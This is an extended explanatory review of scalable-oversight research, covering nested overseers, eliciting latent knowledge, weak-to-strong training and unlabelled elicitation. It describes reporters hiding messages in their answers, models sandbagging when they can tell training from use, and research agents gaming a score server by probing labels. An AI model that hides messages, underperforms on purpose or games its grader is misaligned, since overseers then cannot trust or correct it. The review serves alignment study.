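### How many steps to take

The success rates in the table are for the best number of steps. For each game and each gap, Engels and colleagues tried every number from one to 20 and kept the one with the highest chance that all the steps would succeed.

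A simplified case shows what they were balancing. Suppose every point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Let a be the overseer's advantage in the game over an equally capable opponent, and g the total gap in general ability. With n equal steps, each overseer faces a model that is g/n points more capable, so the whole chain succeeds with probability

(1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))⁻ⁿ

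The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. They use a total gap of 400 points and three possible advantages.

| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 93% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 37% | 90% |

In the middle column, a single step cancels the overseer's whole advantage, so it wins half the time. With two steps, each overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so both win 58% of the time. With eight steps, each overseer is 350 points ahead and wins 88% of the time, but all eight have to win. No overseer in this column can win more than 91% of the time, however small the steps, so adding steps eventually lowers the chance that every overseer wins.

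In the first column, where the overseer has no advantage, small steps never help. The overseer can't do better than an even contest, and each additional step is another chance to lose. Engels and colleagues proved that one step is best in this case, and that when the advantage is overwhelming, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the gap, or about nine for a gap of 1,500.

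Keeping the gap small is therefore useful only if the overseer starts with an advantage, and amplification is one way to provide it. In most of these games, the overseer was a single model. A well-organised team of helpers might do considerably better. In the illustration, raising the overseer's advantage from zero to 400 points raises the best possible result from 9% to 58%. The games don't show how many points a team would add, and correlated errors would limit the gain.

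### From a game to a trusted model

Engels and colleagues measured single rounds and multiplied the results rather than running an actual chain. Multiplying assumes that one round's result doesn't affect the next. They acknowledge that real rounds may depend on one another in ways that make errors either build up or shrink.

The calculation also goes beyond the data. The models' general scores ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so even the results for a gap of 400 assume that the fitted lines continue. The researchers' post about the work, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, says that success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, which depends on the lines continuing much further. In the paper, debate is an exception, with success levelling off near 50%. The experiments took place in early 2025 with models far weaker than today's. Chatbot Arena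 scores also partly measure what people like rather than how capable a model is.

The stronger models misbehaved because they were instructed to. A model that had learned through training to deceive its overseer might be much better at it. The games also made the overseer's job harder in some ways than it has to be, because developers can inspect a model many times before trusting it, and the informed oversight Christiano wanted would let them look inside the model.

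When the overseer wins, the calculation counts the round as a success and makes the losing model the next overseer, assuming that it will now use all its skill for the developers. The biggest omission is that catching a model planting a flaw in a program gives developers a reason not to trust it. They would still have to retrain the model and confirm that it had changed, rather than merely learned which flaws its overseer can find.

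## Whether the combined overseer can know what the strong model knows

An overseer that knew everything its model knew could tell whether retraining had changed the model's aims or only taught it to hide them. The fifth premise is that a combination of weaker models can know everything the strong model knows. But even if the weaker models are good helpers, they might lack a fact that the strong model learned in training.

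### What the overseer would have to know

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) asked whether a large enough team of people can carry out any reasoning that works, or whether people fundamentally can't understand some kinds. He proposed a test called ascription universality. An overseer passes it for a computation, such as a trained model, if the overseer's beliefs are at least as good as any that someone could reasonably ascribe to that computation.

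One can find out what the overseer believes by asking it. A trained model may not answer questions, or may not answer them honestly, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from what it does. If a chess program plays to win, its moves show which positions it treats as good. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, then it "knows" that 113,327 is prime. But the method of inference must not work out the answer itself. A program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, even though it gives the right answer.

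To compare the two sets of beliefs, let E stand for a developer's expectations, Eₒ for the overseer's and Eₘ for those ascribed to the model. The overseer "dominates" the model if, for every quantity X and almost any fact Φ about Eₒ and Eₘ,

E[X | Φ] = E[Eₒ(X) | Φ]

This condition means that, whatever the developer learns about the overseer's and the model's beliefs, the developer still expects X to equal the overseer's estimate. Suppose the overseer gives a bridge a 2% chance of failing, while examining the model's internal computation implies 40%. The overseer meets the condition for this question if a developer who hears both figures would still estimate 2%. If the developer would move towards 40%, the model probably knows something that the overseer doesn't.

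The standard is trust rather than accuracy, because even a foolish model is sometimes right by luck. The result of the test therefore depends on who applies it. Christiano couldn't call a debate judged by Alice universal unless he believed that Alice knew everything he knew. He saw this as a weakness of the definition and hoped someone would find a better one.

No fixed overseer could dominate every model, since a more sophisticated model is always possible. Christiano therefore scales the overseer with the model and hopes that the overseer needs to be only slightly more powerful than the model. In the practical version of the test, the overseer can also study the model, including its internal activity and training data.

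An overseer that knew what the strong model knows would solve informed oversight. If the model copied an essay from an obscure book, the overseer would know about the book too. If it proposed a computer design with a backdoor that it knew would work, the overseer would know about the backdoor.

### Retracing the model's reasoning

Christiano hoped that amplification could pass the test by retracing whatever made a model's predictions good. Suppose training produced a model that predicts poker games from the rules of poker and an assumption that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he is lying. The helpers could write these assumptions down, check them against past games and reach the same conclusions as the model. They could come to trust even an assumption that seemed unlikely at first. If they gave it a one-in-1,000 chance, and it then correctly predicted 20 outcomes that had otherwise looked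 like coin flips, the odds would be about 1,000 to one in its favour.

The task is harder if the model works in unfamiliar terms. Christiano imagines one that simulates every atom in a room containing Alice. The simulation determines what Alice will do next, but no part of it is labelled "Alice". The helpers would need a "bridging" hypothesis, a rule that identifies certain patterns of atoms with her. They could recognise a good one because it would explain many facts about people at once. Christiano hoped that finding it wouldn't be much harder than finding the simulation.

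He was more worried about methods that work but have no supporting argument a person could follow. He also thought none of the designs he listed, including debate and HCH with tools for looking inside the model, was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism.

### An operator who labels their own tricks

Two years later, Christiano and colleagues looked for cases in which this hope would fail. They used a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the SmartVault's reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world where the reporter gives an answer the model knows is wrong. The builder has to start again if the breaker's story is plausible, even if unlikely.

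The builder's problem is that the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, can score as well in training as the direct translator, which reports what the predictor knows. To favor the direct translator, the training data needs scenes that would fool a person watching but still have correct labels. In one proposal, a human operator creates these scenes by running the vault and trying to fool other people, and then labels them.

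Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows about the tampering and labels the scene accordingly. The direct translator's answer matches that label, but the answer from a reporter that predicts the observer's belief does not.

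The breaker answers with a better human simulator, which works out what an observer would conclude after checking all 100 weaknesses. It always does at least as well as the direct translator on the operator's tricks, because each trick started with something a person could think of. In use, however, the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory through a physical effect in its transistors that no person knows about. The better human simulator would check the 100 weaknesses, find nothing and report that the diamond was safe.

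### When explaining costs more than learning

AI helpers are the obvious remedy. They could discover the transistor effect and teach it to the operator, who could then use it in a trick and label the result correctly. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling produces helpers that do science and describe their results as honestly as their abilities and resources allow. Obfuscated arguments and untrustworthy helpers therefore play no part in the counterexample, which goes like this:

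1. The predictor learns by gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. An adjustment can improve the predictions whether or not anyone could explain it.
2. The operator and the helpers learn by "doing science", in a broad sense that includes proposing hypotheses, running experiments and weighing arguments. They change their picture of the world only in ways they understand.
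3. Nothing guarantees that gradient descent and science find the same knowledge for the same amount of computation. Either could be cheaper, depending on the kind of knowledge.
4. The whole method has to be competitive, meaning that it may use only a little more computation than training the predictor without oversight.
5. The predictor may therefore learn facts that the helpers can't afford to find.
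6. A reporter can answer every question as the best-informed overseer within the budget would, and this matches every label. If the vault's AI later exploits a fact which that overseer doesn't know, the reporter answers that the diamond is safe, although the predictor knows that it is gone.

Christiano and colleagues use protein folding as an illustration. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which the AI system AlphaFold predicts. They find it very plausible that a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does would cost significantly more to train than a more powerful future AlphaFold. They imagine a future in which training large networks to predict biological systems might be the best way to study biology, and people might understand nothing about those networks except that their predictions were good.

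Some invented figures show what the budget does. Say that training the predictor costs 100 units and that oversight may add 20.

| What the predictor has learned | Cost of learning it by gradient descent | Cost of discovering and explaining it |
|---|---|---|
| How the vault's doors and locks work | 50 | 5 |
| How a thief could fool the camera's software | 30 | 15 |
| How an effect in the transistors corrupts the camera's memory | 20 | 400 |

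The helpers can explain the locks and the software using exactly 20 units. Explaining the transistor effect would take four times as many units as the whole predictor. Until a better method makes that explanation feasible, no label in the training data can reveal that a reporter ignores the transistors. The helpers wouldn't notice either, because the reporter's answers to every training question would look accurate to them.

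Christiano and colleagues concede that somebody might defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. They didn't see how to show this, but they didn't disprove it.

### Searching for something people can use

If gradient descent finds knowledge so efficiently, people could try to use it to improve their own understanding of the world. This is the idea behind imitative generalisation, which Christiano originally called "learning the prior". In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes (2021) explains it using photographs of dogs as an example.

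Suppose the people labelling the photographs don't know what a husky looks like. They have a labelled set in which every husky stands on snow, and a new set in which some huskies stand on grass. An ordinary network may learn that a husky is any picture with a lot of white pixels in its lower half, since this rule fits the labelled set perfectly. Imitative generalisation instead searches for written instructions, z, that score highly on

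log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions in themselves. The sum measures how much probability people following the instructions would assign to the correct label yᵢ for each photograph xᵢ. Models learn to imitate both kinds of human judgment, so the search can cover far more instructions than people could read.

"A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a picture with white pixels at the bottom" might fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the sum would be the same for both. If people find the first description 100 times as plausible, it scores higher by log 100, or about 4.6. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label the new photographs, and a final model learns from those labels.

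In imitative generalisation, people have to make the predictions themselves from z, so z has to include the information they need to make them. A simpler scheme would have a model make predictions and explain each one, with a penalty for explanations that sounded suspicious, but those explanations might have nothing to do with how the model made its predictions.

For the SmartVault, z would be a new description of how the vault works. If the search found the best description possible with as much computation as it took to train the predictor, the operator could use the transistor effect in a trick, and the gap between science and gradient descent would close.

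Barnes describes this as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* also notes that the original idea left many details open. Instructions that held everything a vision model knows would be extremely long. Amplification might help a person use such a text, but some knowledge may be impossible to express efficiently in words. Barnes thinks explaining how to recognise dog breeds is probably much harder than showing someone examples, and she is even less sure how to help a person understand instructions about protein folding.

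Instead of a text, z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". People could then use parts of the network without understanding how they work. A blind person, for instance, could classify photographs using reliable detectors for ears, tails and fur. But the notes have to be right, and a snow detector wrongly described as a "husky detector" would still do perfectly well on the labelled photographs. A person might notice that the detector responds without any input from the detectors for ears or fur, and reject the note. This check works only if the network has parts that correspond to things people can name.

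### Ontology mismatch

The network that predicts the video best may represent the world in concepts that don't line up with human ones, which is called an ontology mismatch. The builder hoped that the search would add transistors to the operator's picture of the vault and keep the concepts "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, the picture that predicts best contains neither, so an operator who adopted it could predict the video very well and have no idea how to tell whether the diamond was there.

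The easiest examples of a mismatch between a model's concepts and people's come from physics, such as a model that tracks atoms where people think about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find these examples useful to think about but don't expect them to be the real problem. A model might also forecast events from laws about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual believes. The researchers worry most about messy mismatches, in which a model relies on useful patterns that people have no language for. Inside the large language models of 2021, they saw some structures they recognised and a lot they didn't, though they thought the models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had located yet.

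An overseer might at least find such a picture easier to interpret than to discover. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and hand us the code. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules themselves, but with the code they might need only a few years to find which parts correspond to familiar things, and the right match might then be obvious.

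This is Christiano's bridging hypothesis again. The team wanted a general way for people to recognise the right hypothesis for any model, but they didn't have one. Without it, the operator and the helpers still have a model that predicts well and several possible reporters that fit all the labels. The team couldn't say whether this problem made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

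### Hidden messages and chains of reporters

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposals that dealt with every counterexample it had listed so far. *ELK prize results* (2022) reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. ARC answered the main families of winning proposals with new counterexamples.

Many entrants suggested giving people more help from AI. ARC replied that the human simulator it has in mind already represents the limit of that process, where AI helps people train an AI, which helps them train another, and so on. ARC accepted that simulating such an overseer might be too slow or complicated to be an attractive shortcut, or that the overseer might always be right, but said that showing either would require a new argument.

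Other entrants wanted to train the reporter on a series of increasingly careful overseers, H(1), H(2), …, H(N), and hoped it would extrapolate to the truth. This is much like training on R, R′ and R″. But the reporter might learn to imitate an overseer slightly more careful than H(N), who could still miss some kinds of tampering.

One family of winning proposals rewards the reporter for being useful to a second AI, which might have to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. When a thief has fooled the camera completely, the human simulator gives the same answers as if there had been no theft, so the second AI learns little from them. The direct translator's answers reveal the theft and should therefore earn a higher reward.

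However, a reporter could also earn this reward by hiding messages in its answers. It might answer "Yes, it is" to convey one thing about the predictor's state and "It is, yes" to convey another, although a person would take both to mean that the diamond is safe. Developers can close this channel by allowing only a few fixed answers and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The reporter could then hide messages in its answers to questions that nobody can check and on which little else depends, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The answers to ten such yes-or-no questions can encode any one of 1,024 messages.

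Banning irrelevant questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because when tampering is possible, people can't determine many relevant facts from what they see, including whether tampering took place. The reporter could therefore choose even its answer about tampering to encode its message. ARC acknowledged that this counterexample requires an extra pessimistic assumption, because hiding messages in a consistent story may be computationally difficult.

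Another proposal lets the predictor hand over some of its work to an AI that reasons in human concepts. To get useful help, the predictor would seemingly have to describe the situation honestly. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor instead describes an imaginary room where a computer is running whatever calculation the predictor needs. The other AI does that calculation to work out what will happen in the room, so the predictor gets its help from a description that has almost nothing to do with the real vault.

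In the proposal closest to recursive oversight, developers train a series of predictors, M₁, M₂ and so on, each slightly stronger than the last and with its own reporter. They reward each reporter for differing as little as possible from the one before. For a simple enough predictor, the direct translator may be the simplest reporter, so the first reporter could be honest. If each predictor is only slightly different from the last, updating an honest reporter should take less change than replacing it with a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason, because they expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest.

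ARC answers that a predictor can change gradually and still acquire a completely new way of predicting. The new way might at first contribute only 1% to each prediction, but the honest reporter would immediately need a complete translator for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary update adds 3 units of complexity to the reporter, a human simulator adds 50, and a translator for the new way of predicting adds 80. Honesty is the simplest option at every ordinary step, but at this step it is simpler to add a human simulator. The resulting reporter is honest about whatever the predictor works out in the old way, and for the rest it gives the answers people would have believed.

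This is a serious difficulty for Christiano's argument from small steps, because a small increase in ability may involve a large change in how a model represents the world. The predictor might learn to translate between its old and new ways of predicting, and an honest reporter could use that translation. But ARC thinks the predictor could easily gain more by using the same capacity to improve the new way. ARC's argument shows that a chain of honest reporters could fail when a model's representation changes this much, but not how often such changes happen in real models.

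### The price of a better overseer

All these counterexamples concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues start there for two main reasons. A method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people might fail soon after AI becomes superhuman in important areas, with little warning and no time to develop a replacement. Testing a method against simple stories on paper is also much quicker than building it. These are good reasons to look for a guarantee, but they don't show that any particular story is likely.

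The objection to amplification also depends on a tight budget. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, a 2022 forum post, criticizes this dependence. Its author had expected the ELK report to find fundamental reliability flaws in debate and amplification, but the only counterexample was that they might cost too much. The author also finds it hard to imagine cost mattering much in the SmartVault's world, since someone rich enough to build such a vault could presumably pay for better oversight.

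Competition is the best reason to care about cost anyway. Christiano and colleagues want to remove the economic incentive to take risks with models that nobody understands. In the invented figures above, explaining everything the predictor knows would raise the total cost from 100 units to 520. A company would be reluctant to spend that much if its rivals could skip it. The counterexample would matter much less if a law or an agreement made every developer bear the cost. It would also matter less if the real difference in cost were small. The comparison with AlphaFold is an intuition about that difference, not an estimate.

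An overseer may not need to match everything the model knows, either. A predictor could learn thousands of facts about transistors that never affect the diamond, and the overseer would lose little by missing them. Ascription universality covers every belief, so it may be a stronger condition than safety requires. But nobody can tell in advance which facts the overseer can safely miss, since the transistor effect also looked irrelevant until the vault's AI used it.

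### Training an overseer on the model itself

In the ELK counterexample, helpers learn about the world by doing science, while the predictor learns by gradient descent. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), a plan from the AI research group Transluce, proposes training the overseer by gradient descent too, using data from experiments on the model it oversees.

Each experiment is a short Python program that changes something about the overseen model and measures the result. It might change the prompt, train the model further or edit its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. One example tests for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The program generates 20 tasks and gives the model each one with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation. Another model rates the skill of the replies from 0 to 10, and the program records whether the label lowered the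 average by more than 1.5 points.

The oversight model learns to predict some of a program's results from the others. A developer could then tell it that the difference was above 1.5 points and ask what kind of task would produce that. Because the training answers come from running the programs, they don't depend on a person's ability to label them correctly. Transluce hopes to generate about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, or a billion examples. It would start much smaller, with a few tasks and models of up to about eight billion parameters, and continue only if the early stages went well.

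The oversight model would also receive activations directly as input, so it could learn what they predict without anyone first describing them in words. This is close to Christiano's practical version of universality, in which the overseer studies the model. Oversight could also take far fewer resources, since the overseer would no longer have to rediscover everything through science.

Transluce has so far presented a plan but no results, and it's unclear whether the method would reveal that the diamond was gone. In another of its examples, a program looks for goals that a model pursues but denies having. It counts how often the model's replies advance a given goal and how often the model denies that goal when asked, and a separate model judges both. If this judge doesn't recognise that a plan leads to the theft of the diamond, the experiment will find nothing unusual. The oversight model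 could also learn to predict the other model's behaviour and activations very well without connecting them to anything a person would call a diamond.

Even if the combined overseer did make the connection, people would still have to elicit its knowledge, because it would be another large network. Transluce's safeguard is that people can run the program themselves to confirm what the oversight model has found. That should work well for behaviour that an experiment can reproduce, such as sandbagging. It helps less with a single fact about the world that nobody can check.

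### How far the method has to reach

Christiano and colleagues describe two hopes among people who are optimistic about alignment. Some expect it to be easy to get honest answers even from arbitrarily intelligent models. Others expect methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling to fail eventually, but to work until the models trained with them can help solve alignment. Nobody the team had spoken to would accept a permanent failure, in which people couldn't tell whether a factory built by their own AI was making weapons to kill them.

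If the methods only have to last for a while, an overseer with incomplete knowledge may be good enough. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, notes that people often illustrate oversight with an extremely powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that people can't understand. He prefers to treat oversight as a matter of degree. On this view, missing some of what a model knows is not in itself a disaster, and developers should ask how much the overseer misses and what it would take to miss less.

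The temporary strategy ends with people relying on AI systems to do alignment research. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* calls the extreme version full deference, in which people trust the AI with everything and would be in trouble if it were badly misaligned. In the many intermediate stages, people rely on the AI for some things and keep a weaker form of control over it. Recursive oversight would have to work at least until the models were good enough and trustworthy enough for this handover.

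Christiano and colleagues prefer to look for a method that works at any scale. They fear that a temporary one could fail too early, particularly if AI progress is fast. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%. Handing alignment research over to AI systems is also risky because people find that research hard to check. Some researchers doubt that recursive oversight will work for arbitrarily powerful models but are more hopeful about methods that draw on the strong model's own knowledge.

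For the next few generations of models, the temporary strategy seems more realistic. The helpers have also learned by gradient descent, and a helper only slightly weaker than the model it oversees has probably learned many of the same things. It doesn't have to rediscover them through science. But the overseer benefits only if the helper reports what it has learned, so the original problem recurs with a weaker model. Developers would also have to notice when the gap in capability had grown too wide. That could be hard, because in the ELK counterexample the overseer sees nothing wrong with any of the reporter's answers.

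## Whether a model trained by a weaker overseer reports what it knows

An overseer who sees nothing wrong with a model's answers will keep rewarding them, even when the model knows they are wrong. The sixth premise is that a model trained on an overseer's verdicts will still report what it knows, perhaps because it learns honesty on questions the overseer can judge and stays honest on the rest.

### The impossibility theorem

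Friedl and colleagues turned the informal argument about the SmartVault's two reporters into a theorem. They represent a model's situation with a causal influence diagram, in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. Arrows show which of these depend on which others, and an arrow from a circle to a square means that the model has access to that fact when it decides.

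In the main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather using a report from a weather station. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measured temperature, rainfall and wind, and from these measurements to the system's answer. It has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers have no record of the sunshine and can only reward the system for matching their own best guess.

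An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. A football referee who believes a linesman's mistaken offside call and repeats it is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a system has enough information to settle a question and is capable enough to use it, its answer is honest exactly when it is true. Under those conditions, rewarding correct answers also rewards honesty, at least on questions that the developers can judge.

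Predictable mistakes undo this. In the SmartVault, they gave the human simulator the better score. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training includes such mistakes, every system that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. Real models fall short of that maximum, so a few mistakes may do less harm than the theorem implies.

The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes at all during training. The proof goes roughly like this:

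1. Consider two goals, giving the true answer and giving the answer that the evaluator believes.
2. In every training situation the evaluator is right, so the same behaviour is best for both goals.
3. Imagine a system that pursues the evaluator's belief and does so skilfully everywhere. It earns full reward in training, so the feedback gives developers no reason to change it.
4. In some situation outside training, the evaluator would be wrong. There, the system gives the false answer.
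5. If the training method has no preference among systems that earn full reward, it may produce this one.

The evaluator could be a person or an amplified overseer, such as a panel of models or a debate. A better overseer is wrong in fewer situations, but the theorem applies as long as it is wrong in at least one.

Economists have ways to make people reveal what they privately know. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. But this works only if the auctioneer has to hand over the object to the winner. Friedl and colleagues point out that ELK requires a model that answers honestly even when no reward depends on the answer.

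The theorem shows that success can't be guaranteed, which is a much weaker result than showing that success is impossible. The proof depends mostly on step 5, but real training methods favour some reporters over others, and the theorem doesn't establish which. It also covers only methods that judge a model by its behaviour, so developers who could read a model's internal activity might be able to reject the system in step 3. However, the proof assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it leaves out the further difficulty of ontology mismatch.

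### Students that outperform their teachers

Whether real training favours honest reporting is therefore a question for experiments. The best-known ones concern weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels performs better than the labels. Researchers measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

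The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. If the strong model reaches 80% using the weak labels, it has recovered 20 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.67. A strong model that copied the supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would score 60% and have a PGR of zero.

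Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had small models label data for much larger ones, up to GPT-4. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, though PGR could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were closer in ability. In predicting which ChatGPT replies people would prefer, PGR was usually around 0.1. The last result is discouraging for oversight because developers use such predictions to train models.

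Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

They also tried a chain like the one in nested oversight. On chess puzzles, the weakest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, up to the largest. This worked considerably better than having the weakest model teach the largest directly. In early experiments, the chain brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer.

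Surprisingly, a student trained only to copy its teacher can outperform it. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model has already learned much of the task in pretraining, so the labels only have to draw out what it knows. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses a simple statistical model and finds that a student can filter out its teacher's noise but is limited by whatever the teacher is structurally unable to represent. This matches the difference between random and systematic errors in R.

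The student may also do well partly because it never fully learns to imitate its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier explanations give the student some advantage, such as greater capacity or early stopping. It then studies a student with no such advantage, which still can't reproduce its teacher exactly because it sees a limited number of labels. With unlimited labels, Burns and colleagues would expect perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. In their experiments with large gaps in ability between student and teacher, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell as it began to pick up the teacher's mistakes. On language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

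More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students. But Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the teacher is a person. GPT-4 was not trained to predict a small language model's mistakes, but any model trained on human text gets a lot of practice at predicting people, so simulating a human could be much easier to learn than simulating GPT-2. The students' training data probably also included human-written answers to similar questions, which may have made their knowledge easier to draw out than knowledge no person has ever written down.

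Later methods have improved on these results, but *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained by weak teachers still tend to do worse than those trained on correct answers. It also reports that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the student faces a new kind of question.

### What stands out to the model

If labels mainly point to something the model already knows, they could point to the wrong thing. Some researchers have tried to do without labels, relying instead on which answers the model judges to be consistent with each other. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reached 80% accuracy this way on a task where people reached only 60%, matching the result of training on correct labels. But the method failed when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing about the idea of a good poem would lead a model to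 that rule.

Truth is a more natural concept than a taste for sunny poems, but other concepts can be more noticeable. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no labels or only labels for easier questions. They gave models political statements and asked which were factually correct. With almost every method, the answers matched whether a statement leaned left or right more closely than whether it was true. On school mathematics problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the solutions, even though the agreement was unrelated to which solution was right.

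Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, but what a person would believe might stand out to a language model more than the truth does. They also stress that such failures can go unnoticed. They could spot the political pattern only because they had the correct answers, which an overseer would lack on the questions that matter most.

### AI agents work on the problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI agents could find better ways to learn from weak supervision. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

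Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. They shared findings on a forum and could send predictions to a server that returned their PGR. After five days, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The work took 800 hours across all the copies and cost about $18,000.

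One of their methods, which scored 0.78, shows how a strong model can help to correct its own teacher:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders.
2. Use the consistency of its answers, along with the teacher's confidence, to estimate where the teacher is likely to be wrong.
3. Combine the teacher's labels with the strong model's own leanings to get corrected labels.
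4. Train the strong model on these, then use its improved predictions to correct the labels again.

The methods transferred unevenly. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human-tuned methods' score on code. Another method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code, where it relied on initial judgments that the strong model made poorly. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score improved by half a point, which could have been chance. The summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the label-correcting one. In the larger model's data, the initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

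The agents also cheated in ways the team hadn't predicted. Some changed one answer and checked whether their PGR went up, which revealed the correct label. On the coding task, some ran the programs instead of learning to judge them. The researchers disqualified the cheats they found.

Even the honest results depended partly on the answer key, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and keep whatever scored best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this meant using the test set to choose methods. An overseer would have no such scores to guide it on a question that nobody can answer. The success on mathematics shows that a method chosen on one task can work on another, but the results on code and on Sonnet 4 suggest that developers couldn't count on this without checking. The study is strong evidence that AI agents can speed up this research wherever researchers can measure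 success.

### A student that holds back

In these experiments, the strong model had no incentive to hide its abilities. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) examines a harder case, in which researchers trained a capable model to underperform on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. They then tried to recover its full ability using only weaker models as supervisors.

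Training the model to imitate a moderately weaker supervisor's solutions restored nearly full performance. When the supervisor was much weaker, imitation alone was not enough. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit the supervisor's mistakes. Combining the two methods worked, because imitating the weak solutions broke the model's habit of underperforming, and reinforcement learning could then improve on real attempts.

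This is one of the more hopeful results for the premise, since the supervisors recovered an ability they lacked. But it depended on the model being unable to distinguish training from ordinary use. A model that could distinguish them sometimes performed well in training and then underperformed again afterwards. The researchers had also given the model its habit of underperforming, and a habit that a model developed on its own might be harder to break.

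Solving problems also differs from reporting facts. A model that stops holding back on mathematics produces better solutions, which earn more reward even from a mediocre judge. But a model that knows a diamond has been stolen and still reports it as safe may already be earning all the reward its judge can give.

### Describing a better evaluator

Harris and colleagues try to use a model's tendency to adapt to its evaluator, in a method they call evaluation-conditioned training. If a model gives answers its evaluator would accept, developers can train it with accurate descriptions of flawed evaluators, then describe a flawless one when they use the model.

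In an experiment with one-digit sums, models trained with correct labels averaged 74% accuracy when the label described an evaluator who could not be swayed. Accuracy was 52% for models trained without labels and 48% for models trained with shuffled labels that no longer matched the rewards. The result with shuffled labels shows that the content of the labels mattered, not just the extra text.

Another experiment trained a small Llama model on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant, with each text labelled accordingly. When asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed 65% of the time, compared with 50% for models trained without labels or with shuffled ones. Before this training, it had been even-handed 82% of the time, so the labels limited the damage from slanted data but did not improve on the original model. An AI judge scored the writing, and the training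 texts came from a closely related model, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as a rough guide.

The method could be useful when developers know how their feedback is flawed. The impossibility theorem still applies, because a model could take "an evaluator who cannot be swayed" to mean a very careful person rather than one who knows everything. Both interpretations lead to the same answers on one-digit sums, since a careful person knows those. But if asked about tampering that no person could detect, a model imitating the careful person would still say that the diamond was safe.

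### Siding with the grader

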